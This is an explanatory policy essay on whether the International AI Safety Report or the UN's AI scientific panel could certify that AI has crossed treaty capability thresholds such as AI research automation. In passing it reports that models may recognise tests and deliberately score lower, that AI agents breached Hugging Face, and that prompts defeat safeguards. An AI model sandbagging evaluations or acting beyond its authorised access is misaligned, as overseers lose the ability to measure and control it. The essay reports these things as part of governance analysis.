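# Could the international AI science panels certify when an agreed capability threshold has been crossed?

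## What a capability trigger is and why someone must certify it

A capability trigger is a clause in an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) that brings duties into force once AI systems reach a stated level of ability, called the capability milestone. Governments could sign such an agreement today and carry on as before until AI reaches the milestone. They would then have to meet and consult, for instance, or limit the training of more powerful systems. No treaty with such a clause is in force. The idea appeals mostly to people who think that governments won't accept limits on AI now but may need them quickly later.

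Someone would have to declare that AI had reached the milestone. Two bodies already advise governments on the science of AI: the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a recurring review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Whether either could make the declaration depends first on what kind of declaration it would be.

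### Agreements that wait

Many treaties take effect only when a condition is met. The Paris Agreement, which states adopted in December 2015, did not bind anyone until at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. That took less than a year, and anyone could check it with a list of ratifications and a table of emissions. A capability trigger has the same legal form, but its condition is much harder to check, because counting can't show whether AI has become able to do something.

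Why would a state accept tomorrow a duty that it refuses today? One such refusal came in November 2026, when scores of countries ended a week of UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons (machines that select and attack targets without human control) without committing to binding limits. They gave themselves two more years to work on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

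A duty that may never take effect is easier to accept. It costs nothing in this year's budget and takes no contracts from domestic laboratories. It also lets people who disagree about the future sign the same text. A minister who thinks AI will never do the work of AI researchers can sign because they expect the clause never to apply, while one who expects AI to do that work within two years can sign it as insurance. If the duty falls on all parties at the same moment, no state has to hold back alone. Sometimes agreement is also easier because negotiators don't know which side of the threshold their country will be on, but this is a weak reason for AI, where most people would name the same two countries as likely to get there first.

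But these reasons weaken as the milestone approaches. Once it is reached, a minister who signed because it seemed unreachable will strongly want to be told that it hasn't been. The dispute that the parties avoided at signing then returns as a dispute over whether AI has met the condition, and its outcome depends mostly on that one finding of fact.

### Three jobs

Moving from evidence to consequences involves three different jobs. Assessment means gathering and weighing the published evidence and saying what is known and what is disputed. Certification is a formal finding by an authorized body that AI has or has not reached a defined milestone. Decision is the political act of applying the consequences the agreement sets for that milestone.

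Weather-indexed crop insurance shows simply how different people can do each. The farmer and the insurer agree in advance that the insurer will pay a fixed sum if the rain gauge at a named station collects less than, say, 200 millimetres between June and August. The national weather service reads the gauge and publishes the figures without knowing who holds a policy. A calculation agent, which both sides accepted when they signed, adds up the season's rainfall. If the total is 187 millimetres, the agent declares it below the threshold and the insurer pays. This avoids the argument that follows under an ordinary policy, when the insurer sends someone to look at a failed field and the two sides dispute how much of the loss came from drought and how much from bad farming.

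The weather service's role is the closest to assessment, though a scientific panel has to weigh conflicting studies, whereas the service reads a rain gauge. The agent's role corresponds to certification, and the insurer's payment to the decision. The comparison is weakest for the decision, because an insurer that refuses to pay ends up in court, while a government that refuses to limit its laboratories may face nothing worse than complaints. Certification can't force a decision, but it can make the refusal visible, because the government can no longer claim that the condition hasn't been met.

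These contracts can fail through what insurers call basis risk. Rain may fall on the weather station but miss the farm, so the farmer is ruined even though the agent's finding is correct. A capability milestone defined by a particular test has the same weakness. A certifier might correctly find that AI has passed the test when what governments feared is still years off, or that it has not passed when what they feared is already happening. Narrower definitions are easier to certify, but they are also easier to satisfy or miss for reasons that don't matter.

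One party can do all three jobs, and in AI this is the usual arrangement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, contains something close to a real trigger. The campaign site of the Global Call for AI Red Lines notes that, for models above a critical level of cyberattack ability, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote the condition, judges whether a model meets it and would carry out the halt.

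Governments do this too. In June 2026 a US directive required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* said the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it. A separate certifier that published its reasons would exist to answer those questions.

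### An example clause

A clause in an agreement could require the parties to consult within 30 days once AI systems do most of the AI research at any laboratory. A stricter version would require them to limit the training of new models. The milestone is AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers. People who worry about it think that AI that improves AI could make progress too fast for governments to respond. The clause's wording becomes unclear when someone has to certify that a laboratory has reached the milestone.

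"Most" could refer to working hours, tasks, lines of code or progress. If a laboratory's AI agents write nine tenths of the code, run seven tenths of the experiments and choose none of the research questions, the laboratory is far past the threshold when measured by code, but not when measured by who chooses the questions. A bare majority may also be the wrong threshold. In a crude model where AI finishes its share *s* of the work instantly and the rest goes at the old human pace, research runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is about twice as fast at a share of 51%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Real laboratories are messier, since some tasks run side by side and experiments take computing time whoever designs them. Still, a drafter who fears a tenfold acceleration and writes "most" has set the trigger at about a doubling.

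The word "any" makes it much easier to certify that AI has reached the milestone than that it has not. One good case is enough to show that it has, but a certifier can't rule it out without knowing what goes on in every laboratory, including secret military ones and companies that do their best work on models they haven't released. Most of the time, then, an honest certifier could say only that it knows of no laboratory that has reached the milestone. The parties would have to settle in the text whether that counts as a finding, and what counts as a laboratory, since three people with many AI agents might qualify.

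"AI research" has no agreed boundary either. Designing a new training method clearly counts. Fixing a broken data pipeline, labelling examples, tuning settings by automated search and designing chips are all arguable, and laboratories had automated some of this work long before anyone worried about it. The word "do" is also ambiguous. If an agent runs a project for a week and a human approves the result in ten minutes, people could disagree about who did the research.

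*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), describes one of the ordinary remedies for these problems. Drafters define what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, acknowledge a grey area between them, and work through case studies until the remaining doubt is negligible. The post contrasts "power-seeking" by an AI system, which is very hard to define, with self-replication, which involves identifiable actions. AI research automation seems to fall somewhere in the middle. Its parts are observable, but the drafters have to choose how to combine them, because evidence alone can't settle that. If they leave the choice open, the certifier will make it and will in effect be writing part of the agreement.

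Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of leading researchers from China and the West, put the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says developers should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". The OECD post agrees, but says that developers probably cannot do this for today's language models, because the models' workings are opaque and people keep finding prompts that defeat their safeguards. Proof is easier for a trigger like the example clause, which concerns what is already happening inside a laboratory that has records of it, than for a red line that requires a guarantee about everything a system might ever do. The parties could therefore borrow the rule and presume that a laboratory has reached the milestone unless it opens its records and shows otherwise. That would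 remove much of the difficulty with "any" for known laboratories, but would not help with hidden ones.

### Why the parties cannot certify for themselves

The developer knows the most about whether a threshold has been crossed, because its staff can see how much of the work the AI agents do, while outsiders mostly see what the company publishes. But if the finding brings limits on training, the developer has a strong incentive to deny that the threshold has been crossed yet. Before any limits apply, it may have the opposite incentive, since a company that claims its AI is starting to improve itself looks impressive to investors and recruits. Because of these incentives, the developer's public statements are poor evidence in both cases.

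The developer's government shares some of this interest, because it gains tax revenue, military advantage and standing from having the leading laboratory. Rival governments would like the certifier to find that other countries' laboratories have crossed the threshold and their own have not. What rival companies want depends on whom the clause limits. They gain from a finding if the limits fall only on the laboratory that crossed the line, but a company a few months behind may feel differently if the limits fall on everyone. The OECD post says that competition for leadership in AI generally rewards speed over safety, and a certifier would have to make its finding amid that competition.

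How strong these pulls are depends on what the finding requires. A government could accept a finding that only obliges the parties to consult, even if it thought the finding was wrong. If a finding would stop a training run worth billions, the parties would dispute every word of the definition. So the stricter the duty, the more independent the certifier has to be.

Hiring an outside auditor is the obvious partial solution. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and will aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by the end of January. Giving an outsider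 access to the company has some value, but the company picks and pays the auditor, so a foreign government has little reason to trust the auditor's findings.

### The 2025 call for red lines

The best-known attempt to get governments to agree on limits of this kind is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced at a UN meeting in New York on 22 September 2025. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning international prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit, and to make them operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line forbids something, while a trigger activates duties, but both require someone to determine whether a system has reached a certain point.

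The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reported more than 200 people and 70 organisations among the first signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By mid-2026 the campaign claimed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include prominent Chinese scientists, such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, and senior people at AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, also signed.

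The organisers endorsed no particular red line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include a ban on letting AI control nuclear launches and a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The second ban comes close to the example clause. After six workshops in five countries, the organisers reported six recurring areas of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, children's safety and loss of control. The list does not name automation of AI research.

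The campaign was fairly specific about verification in its answers to common questions, though it warns that these may not reflect every signatory's view. It said any treaty should have auditable verification and an independent oversight body set up by the parties. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, could write the auditing protocols and check that companies and countries comply. The organisers thought the international network of government AI safety institutes was well placed to help. They suggested that the UN Panel help to define the red lines, by writing a brief on the scientific consensus about which ones are clear and verifiable, and leave the checking to another body.

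With the deadline weeks away, governments have not reached the agreement, though they have issued some related statements. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 9 November nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to independent third-party evaluation, but contains no red lines or triggers. CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

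Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, in effect setting a new deadline a year after the campaign's (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the UN Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and that states still have to agree on, among other things, common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and governments will hold their next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. According to Biometric Update, it is still unsettled who would have the power to enforce any rules.

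There are three main views on who should certify a capability trigger if states write one into an agreement. One is that the Safety Report or the UN Panel should do it. Another is that states should build a separate certifier. The third is that governments should make the judgement themselves, with the scientists as advisers.

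## How the two panels were created and what they may do

Whether the Safety Report or the UN Panel could certify a milestone depends partly on what governments have authorised them to do. Governments set up both as scientific advisers, less than two years apart. The UN Panel has a founding resolution with published rules. The Safety Report grew out of a summit agreement and has a much weaker legal basis.

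### A report that began at a summit

At the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, thirty nations agreed to support an international and independent report on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced AI, according to the UK government. They signed no treaty and founded no organisation to produce it. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and is now called the AI Security Institute, did much of the organising. Its *Third progress report* lists the publication of the international report's principles among the institute's early achievements, along with hiring 23 researchers and starting to test models before release.

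Bengio has chaired the report throughout, and each edition has come out in time for a summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second full edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of that month's summit in India.

A yearly report is slow for this subject, so in October and November 2025 the team published two Key Updates, shorter papers on the most important developments between full editions. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains in its foreword that significant changes in AI can take months, or sometimes only weeks. The team apparently decides when to publish an update based on its own judgement and its budget.

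*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also dealt with bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio's foreword says the scope was narrowed partly to complement the UN Panel's broader work. The narrower scope helps anyone looking for a certifier, because a milestone such as the automation of AI research falls well within it.

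More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the panel's members, and this is the main formal way for governments to influence the text. Australia, for instance, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. The nominees give only technical feedback, and the writers adopt what they think appropriate. Because the writers have full discretion over the content and the chair, Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the report, no government can veto any of the text.

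The 2026 edition names 29 of the nominating countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The list includes China but not the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. It may be incomplete, since it begins with the word "including".

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, according to a November 2025 press release from the chair's office. Nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio advises. The Crown owns the copyright, and the UK's technology ministry published both Key Updates in its own research series. The 2026 edition lists no donors among its contributors, so British taxpayers presumably cover most of the cost.

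This arrangement is quick to run but easy to end. The countries at Bletchley made a political commitment, so a British government that lost interest could probably stop commissioning new editions without breaking any international obligation. An agreement that relied on the Safety Report to certify that a threshold had been crossed would therefore depend on the UK's continued support, possibly for decades.

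### The negotiations over the UN Panel

The UN Panel began as a recommendation from the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, the body spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a scientific basis. In September 2024 governments took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology annexed to a wider UN agreement, the Pact for the Future. They decided to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others, but left the terms of both for later.

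Negotiations over the terms lasted until August 2025. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the disputes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). His bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel so they could guide its administration, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies. Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies out of its substantive work, because those agencies compete for mandates and donors' money.

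Over the same months, governments tightened the Panel's limits on military AI. The second revision of the text (UN, 2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. In the third revision, published in June, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth, dated 17 July, went further and restricted both bodies to non-military AI, and the final text kept that restriction.

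The change matters because a resolution that only focused on civilian AI might have left the Panel free to discuss a military system when the evidence concerned one. The final limit appears in the preamble, after the words "bearing in mind", rather than in its own numbered paragraph. Lawyers usually give preambles less weight, so someone could argue that the limit guides the Panel without binding it. The Panel hasn't made this argument. Its first publication, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, treats the limit as explicit and excludes military applications, lethal autonomous weapons, and the misuse of chemical and biological technologies insofar as that misuse concerns the military domain (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

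The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025.

### The rules in resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long, and about half of it concerns the Dialogue. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, weighing expertise, range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. He must give "due consideration" to candidates whom states put forward. The General Assembly then appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing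 country.

Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must keep disclosing them while they serve. The General Assembly did not specify which interests disqualify a candidate, whether the public may see the disclosures, or when a member must stay out of a discussion. These gaps do little harm when the Panel surveys a whole field, but they would matter much more if it had to rule on whether a particular company had crossed a threshold, because a member with shares in that company or its main rival would have a direct stake in the answer. As UN "experts on mission", a legal status with its own code of conduct, members also promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, a duty the resolution doesn't mention.

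The Panel's task is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its yearly summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments what the evidence suggests about a choice they face, but not what to choose. Members may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

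The wording on outputs between annual reports is ambiguous. The Panel is to produce one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Read strictly, this could mean that the briefs are chapters of the annual report. The Panel reads it as permission to publish briefs in addition to the annual report, and so does Oweke, who knows the negotiations. He adds that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. A certifier would probably depend on this power, since the parties to an agreement can hardly wait up to a year to learn whether a threshold has been crossed. But the Panel decides whether to write a brief, and no state or group of states has a right to demand one.

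Governments hear from the Panel but do not approve what it writes. The co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year and take part in a discussion there, and the Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue. The resolution does not provide for governments to review drafts. Governments have more control over who sits on the UN Panel than over who writes the Safety Report, but they have less input into the Panel's text, because the Safety Report's advisers comment on a draft.

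The General Assembly also did not specify how the Panel should reach decisions. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles, so they accepted a vague text in order to get one adopted. They did not say who should write the rules of procedure, whereas the UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that writes them.

The Secretary-General must staff the Panel from existing resources, and the General Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. In the *Preliminary Report*, the secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund, and wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without them. According to Oweke, member states were unwilling to place the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and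 wanted to draw on agencies across the UN system. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with help from staff at several other UN agencies. Staff from the UN's own university help with editing and drafting, and report to the Panel on matters of substance.

The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The current members serve until February 2029, so the Assembly could end the Panel or change its terms of reference during their term.

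### The UN Panel's first year

The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, in a vote that was not unanimous. The members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines five months earlier. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the most the rules allow, while Russia, India, Iran and Israel have one each. Besides Bengio, two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, worked on the 2026 Safety Report as senior advisers. The two bodies are therefore less separate than their legal origins suggest, and if a state asked one to check the other's finding, some of the same people could work on both the finding and the check.

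The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its members first met in March and first met in person in Madrid in April. They finished the *Preliminary Report* within about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It came out on 1 July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights, health and education, and child safety, so AI capabilities take up a much smaller share of it than of the Safety Report. It represents "a broad consensus" of the members, who did not have to endorse every point.

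On 21 September the Panel published its first thematic brief, on the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and announced it in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The *Preliminary Report* had suggested topics for briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not this incident. The Panel had said that it would also respond to pressing issues as they arose. The list also omitted AI research automation, but the September brief suggests that the list doesn't constrain the Panel much.

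The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel (2026) described the 2027 edition as its first comprehensive one when it announced the *Preliminary Report*. Neither body appears to have received a new mandate since October 2026. In November, Guterres asked states for a framework on AI risks with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026), but he does not seem to have proposed that the UN Panel provide it.

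| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Political commitment at the 2023 Bletchley summit; commission from the UK government | General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) |
| Membership | A chair and more than 30 writers | 40 experts with three-year terms, serving in a personal capacity |
| Government role | More than 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | States may propose candidates; the General Assembly appoints members; no review of drafts |
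| Last word on the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Frequency | Roughly yearly, in time for AI summits | One report a year, for the Global Dialogue |
| Off-cycle outputs | Key Updates, two in late 2025 | Thematic briefs, the first in September 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | No stated right | No stated right |
| Findings on named companies | No stated power | No stated power, but the first brief assessed an incident at OpenAI |
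| Continuation | Depends on the UK government | General Assembly may decide in its 82nd session |

### No power to certify or inspect

Neither body has the authority to certify anything. The resolution does not empower the UN Panel to make a formal finding with legal effect, and no state has promised to accept the Panel's conclusions as final. The Safety Report aims to synthesise evidence to inform policymaking, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. But these rules don't forbid certification. Parties to a future agreement could specify that its duties begin when the UN Panel reports that AI has reached a certain milestone. The legal force would then come from their agreement, and the Panel could still decline to say whether AI had reached the milestone, because its present rules require only a general annual report.

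The ban on prescribing policy is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. If the Panel found that AI agents had done most of the research at some laboratory in March, it would be stating a fact, and any resulting limits on training would come from the parties' earlier agreement. But if the parties defined the milestone loosely, the Panel would have to choose the measure itself, and a government that opposed the limits could reasonably complain that the scientists were making policy.

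The restriction to existing research is more serious. Both bodies review other people's work, so they can say little about a milestone if the evidence is in a company's private records. The resolution doesn't oblige laboratories or states to open their files to the UN Panel, hand over unreleased models or even answer its letters. The Panel can consult outsiders informally, and after the September brief Guterres encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, but laboratories can ignore that invitation. The Safety Report is closer to the evidence, since most of its secretariat works for an institute that tests models before their release. But Bengio and colleagues describe a process of synthesis and review that gives the writers no right to use the institute's confidential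 results.

The military limit causes a separate problem for a clause that covers "any laboratory". A defence ministry's own laboratory that automated most of its AI research would meet the condition, but the UN Panel could not look into it. Commercial laboratories with military customers are a harder case. When the Panel dealt with chemical and biological risks, it excluded only those that concern the military domain. By the same reasoning, it could study how a company automates research on a general-purpose model even if an army later buys that model. The company's government might not accept this, though, and the resolution names nobody to settle the disagreement.

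Both bodies also publish their reports with disclaimers that would be out of place on a certificate. The Safety Report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", although the chair is responsible for it. The *Preliminary Report* does not represent the views of the United Nations, and no member has to agree with all of it. Such disclaimers make sense for a long review of a disputed field, where an expert may accept most chapters and doubt one. But certifying a threshold requires a yes or a no, and neither body has a public rule for how many of its experts must agree before it can give one. If 22 of the UN Panel's 40 members thought that AI had reached the milestone and 18 did not, the Panel's present practice would be to describe the disagreement.

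Governments could change most of this. The UK could commission a different kind of output from the Safety Report's team without any vote, but other states would be accepting findings from a body the UK had hired. Changing the UN Panel's role would take longer, but the Panel has written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". In 2027 the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on priorities for AI governance, and their conclusions will feed into the review at which the General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms.

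A September 2026 declaration by 21 countries and the European Commission called for exploring an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", dpa-AFX reported. The signatories wanted to build on existing international mechanisms, but apparently did not say whether these included the UN Panel.

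## The case for giving the role to the existing panels

Few people, if any, have argued in print that the UN Panel or the Safety Report should certify a capability threshold. The closest proposals give the job to someone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit advanced models and could pause their development. It treats building scientific consensus as a separate process from auditing. Bengio, who leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, doesn't seem to have claimed the role for either body. In September 2026 he asked that developers demonstrate the safety of their systems to "independent experts", but didn't suggest that the Panel provide them (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In October he joined 400 scientists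 who called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

The case for the panels therefore has to rest on what supporters say the panels do well. It is stronger than the shortage of advocates suggests.

### Earlier proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

For most of a decade people have wanted an AI body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI in 2018, but it became the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that ran projects on responsible use. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an expert body to tell governments what AI could do and predict what was coming. *The Future of International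 Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) took up the subject for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted countries to share an understanding of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose.

These were plans for assessment, and some supporters of the UN Panel want it to keep to that role. In a 2025 United Nations University brief, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues argue that scientific bodies keep their credibility by leaving regulation to others.

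Governments considered giving the UN Panel an explicit role in judging capabilities. A February 2025 negotiating paper listed "capability assessments" among the Panel's tasks (United Nations, 2025), but the General Assembly's final resolution mentioned only opportunities, risks and impacts. A state that wanted to keep the Panel away from thresholds could cite this omission. However, the Panel would struggle to assess the risks of AI without assessing what AI can do, and it describes its own mandate as covering the "state, risks and capabilities" of AI.

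### What the panels already have

The best argument for using the existing panels is probably the time it would take to create a new one. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General set up the advisory body that recommended the Panel. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces the idea for that body to a 2020 UN plan. Costa Rica and Spain later led negotiations over the Panel's terms, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes as arduous. The Panel's first report came out in July 2026, so it took two years and nine months to get a report from a body that can't inspect anything or compel anyone.

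If governments answered Guterres's November 2026 call for a risk framework by founding a new body, and moved at the same pace, its first report would appear in August 2029. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for 33 months, AI would be completing tasks roughly 26 to 300 times as long by the time the first report appeared. A new body might move faster than this, because states that had just agreed on a trigger would have more reason to hurry, and a treaty among a few countries wouldn't need a worldwide negotiation, but even a one-year delay could matter.

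Both panels can also publish between annual reports, as they did with the Key Updates and the September brief. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* mentions another thematic paper, in which the Panel stressed the value of testing AI in local languages. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres praised the members for delivering the first report "in record time" when he presented it, and called on them to provide "an authoritative reference point". The Panel will lose its most prominent backer when he leaves office at the end of December.

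The UN Panel's membership would be hard to reproduce. No state voted against creating it, and the Secretary-General picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. Americans, Chinese and a Russian, Andrei Neznamov, put their names to the same *Preliminary Report*. Fudan University, in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), welcomed the Panel's work as "a factual baseline that all countries can refer to". That is the university's view, not the Chinese government's, but a new certifier would have to earn this kind of acceptance from scratch. The Safety Report is weaker on this point, since the United States is missing from its published list of nominating countries.

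The last argument is that the panels' members already weigh imperfect evidence as part of their work. No single test can settle whether AI does most of the research at a laboratory. The Panel explains in the *Preliminary Report* that AI models may have memorised the answers to published tests, and that some may recognise a test and deliberately score lower. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet "certify" a system as safe. Certifying an ability should be easier than certifying safety, because a convincing demonstration is enough, but it would still take more than one test.

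A certifier for the example clause would have to combine several kinds of evidence. A laboratory's own figures for AI-written code describe real work, but the company has a stake in what they show. Outside researchers can set agents whole research projects and judge the results independently, but they can run only a few, and the projects may not resemble a laboratory's daily work. Interviews with staff would show who really makes the decisions, though employees may be guessing. If all of these agreed, the finding would be fairly reliable, because their errors are likely to have different causes. Members of both panels already make such comparisons, but they have no right to see the private evidence, which weakens this argument.

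### Adding the task to the UN Panel's mandate

The General Assembly could give the Panel the job directly by passing a resolution that amends the Panel's terms of reference. A group of states would propose it, most naturally at the coming review of those terms, though the Assembly can pass a new resolution at any session. The resolution would have to describe the milestone or refer to an agreement that does, say how many Panel members must agree, and set a deadline for an answer. It would also have to lift the restriction to existing research if the members are to examine company records. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and under the UN Charter a simple majority settles most questions, though budget decisions need two thirds of those voting.

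The change would be easier to block than those rules suggest. If a majority outvoted the United States or China, a country with some of the leading laboratories would have rejected the certifier. Reopening the terms would also let every state propose changes. Developing countries that wanted closer links between governments and the Panel could ask for them again, and a state that dislikes the Panel could try to end it.

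Even a successful vote would only oblige the Panel to answer the question. The Assembly can't normally impose duties on states by resolution, so the Panel's answer would have no legal consequences for states until they signed an agreement that specified them.

### Naming the Panel in a separate agreement

Governments could instead leave the mandate alone and build a treaty around what the Panel already publishes. The parties might agree to consult within 30 days of any Panel report that finds AI doing most of the research at a laboratory. The Panel would continue its annual reports and briefs, and when one contained that finding, the treaty's depositary (the government or office that keeps the official text) would notify the parties and the 30 days would begin. Crop insurance can work in a similar way, with a weather service's published readings triggering payouts.

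Giving an existing panel this role needs only the consent of the parties, so two governments could do it without asking the General Assembly. States have relied on existing bodies before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty settled the details of inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was already operating when they signed. The UN committee on atomic radiation, created by the General Assembly in 1955, is a closer parallel. It has no regulatory powers, but Velasco and colleagues note that the agency draws on its findings in shaping safety standards.

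The weakness is that the parties couldn't compel the Panel to answer. A treaty can't impose duties on a body that hasn't agreed to it, so the members could ignore the question or hedge their answer too much to settle it. The Assembly could also end the Panel, so the drafters would need to name a substitute. The members now write to inform readers, but they would soon learn that one sentence in a report could trigger limits on training, and they would end up bargaining over that sentence while their governments and employers watched.

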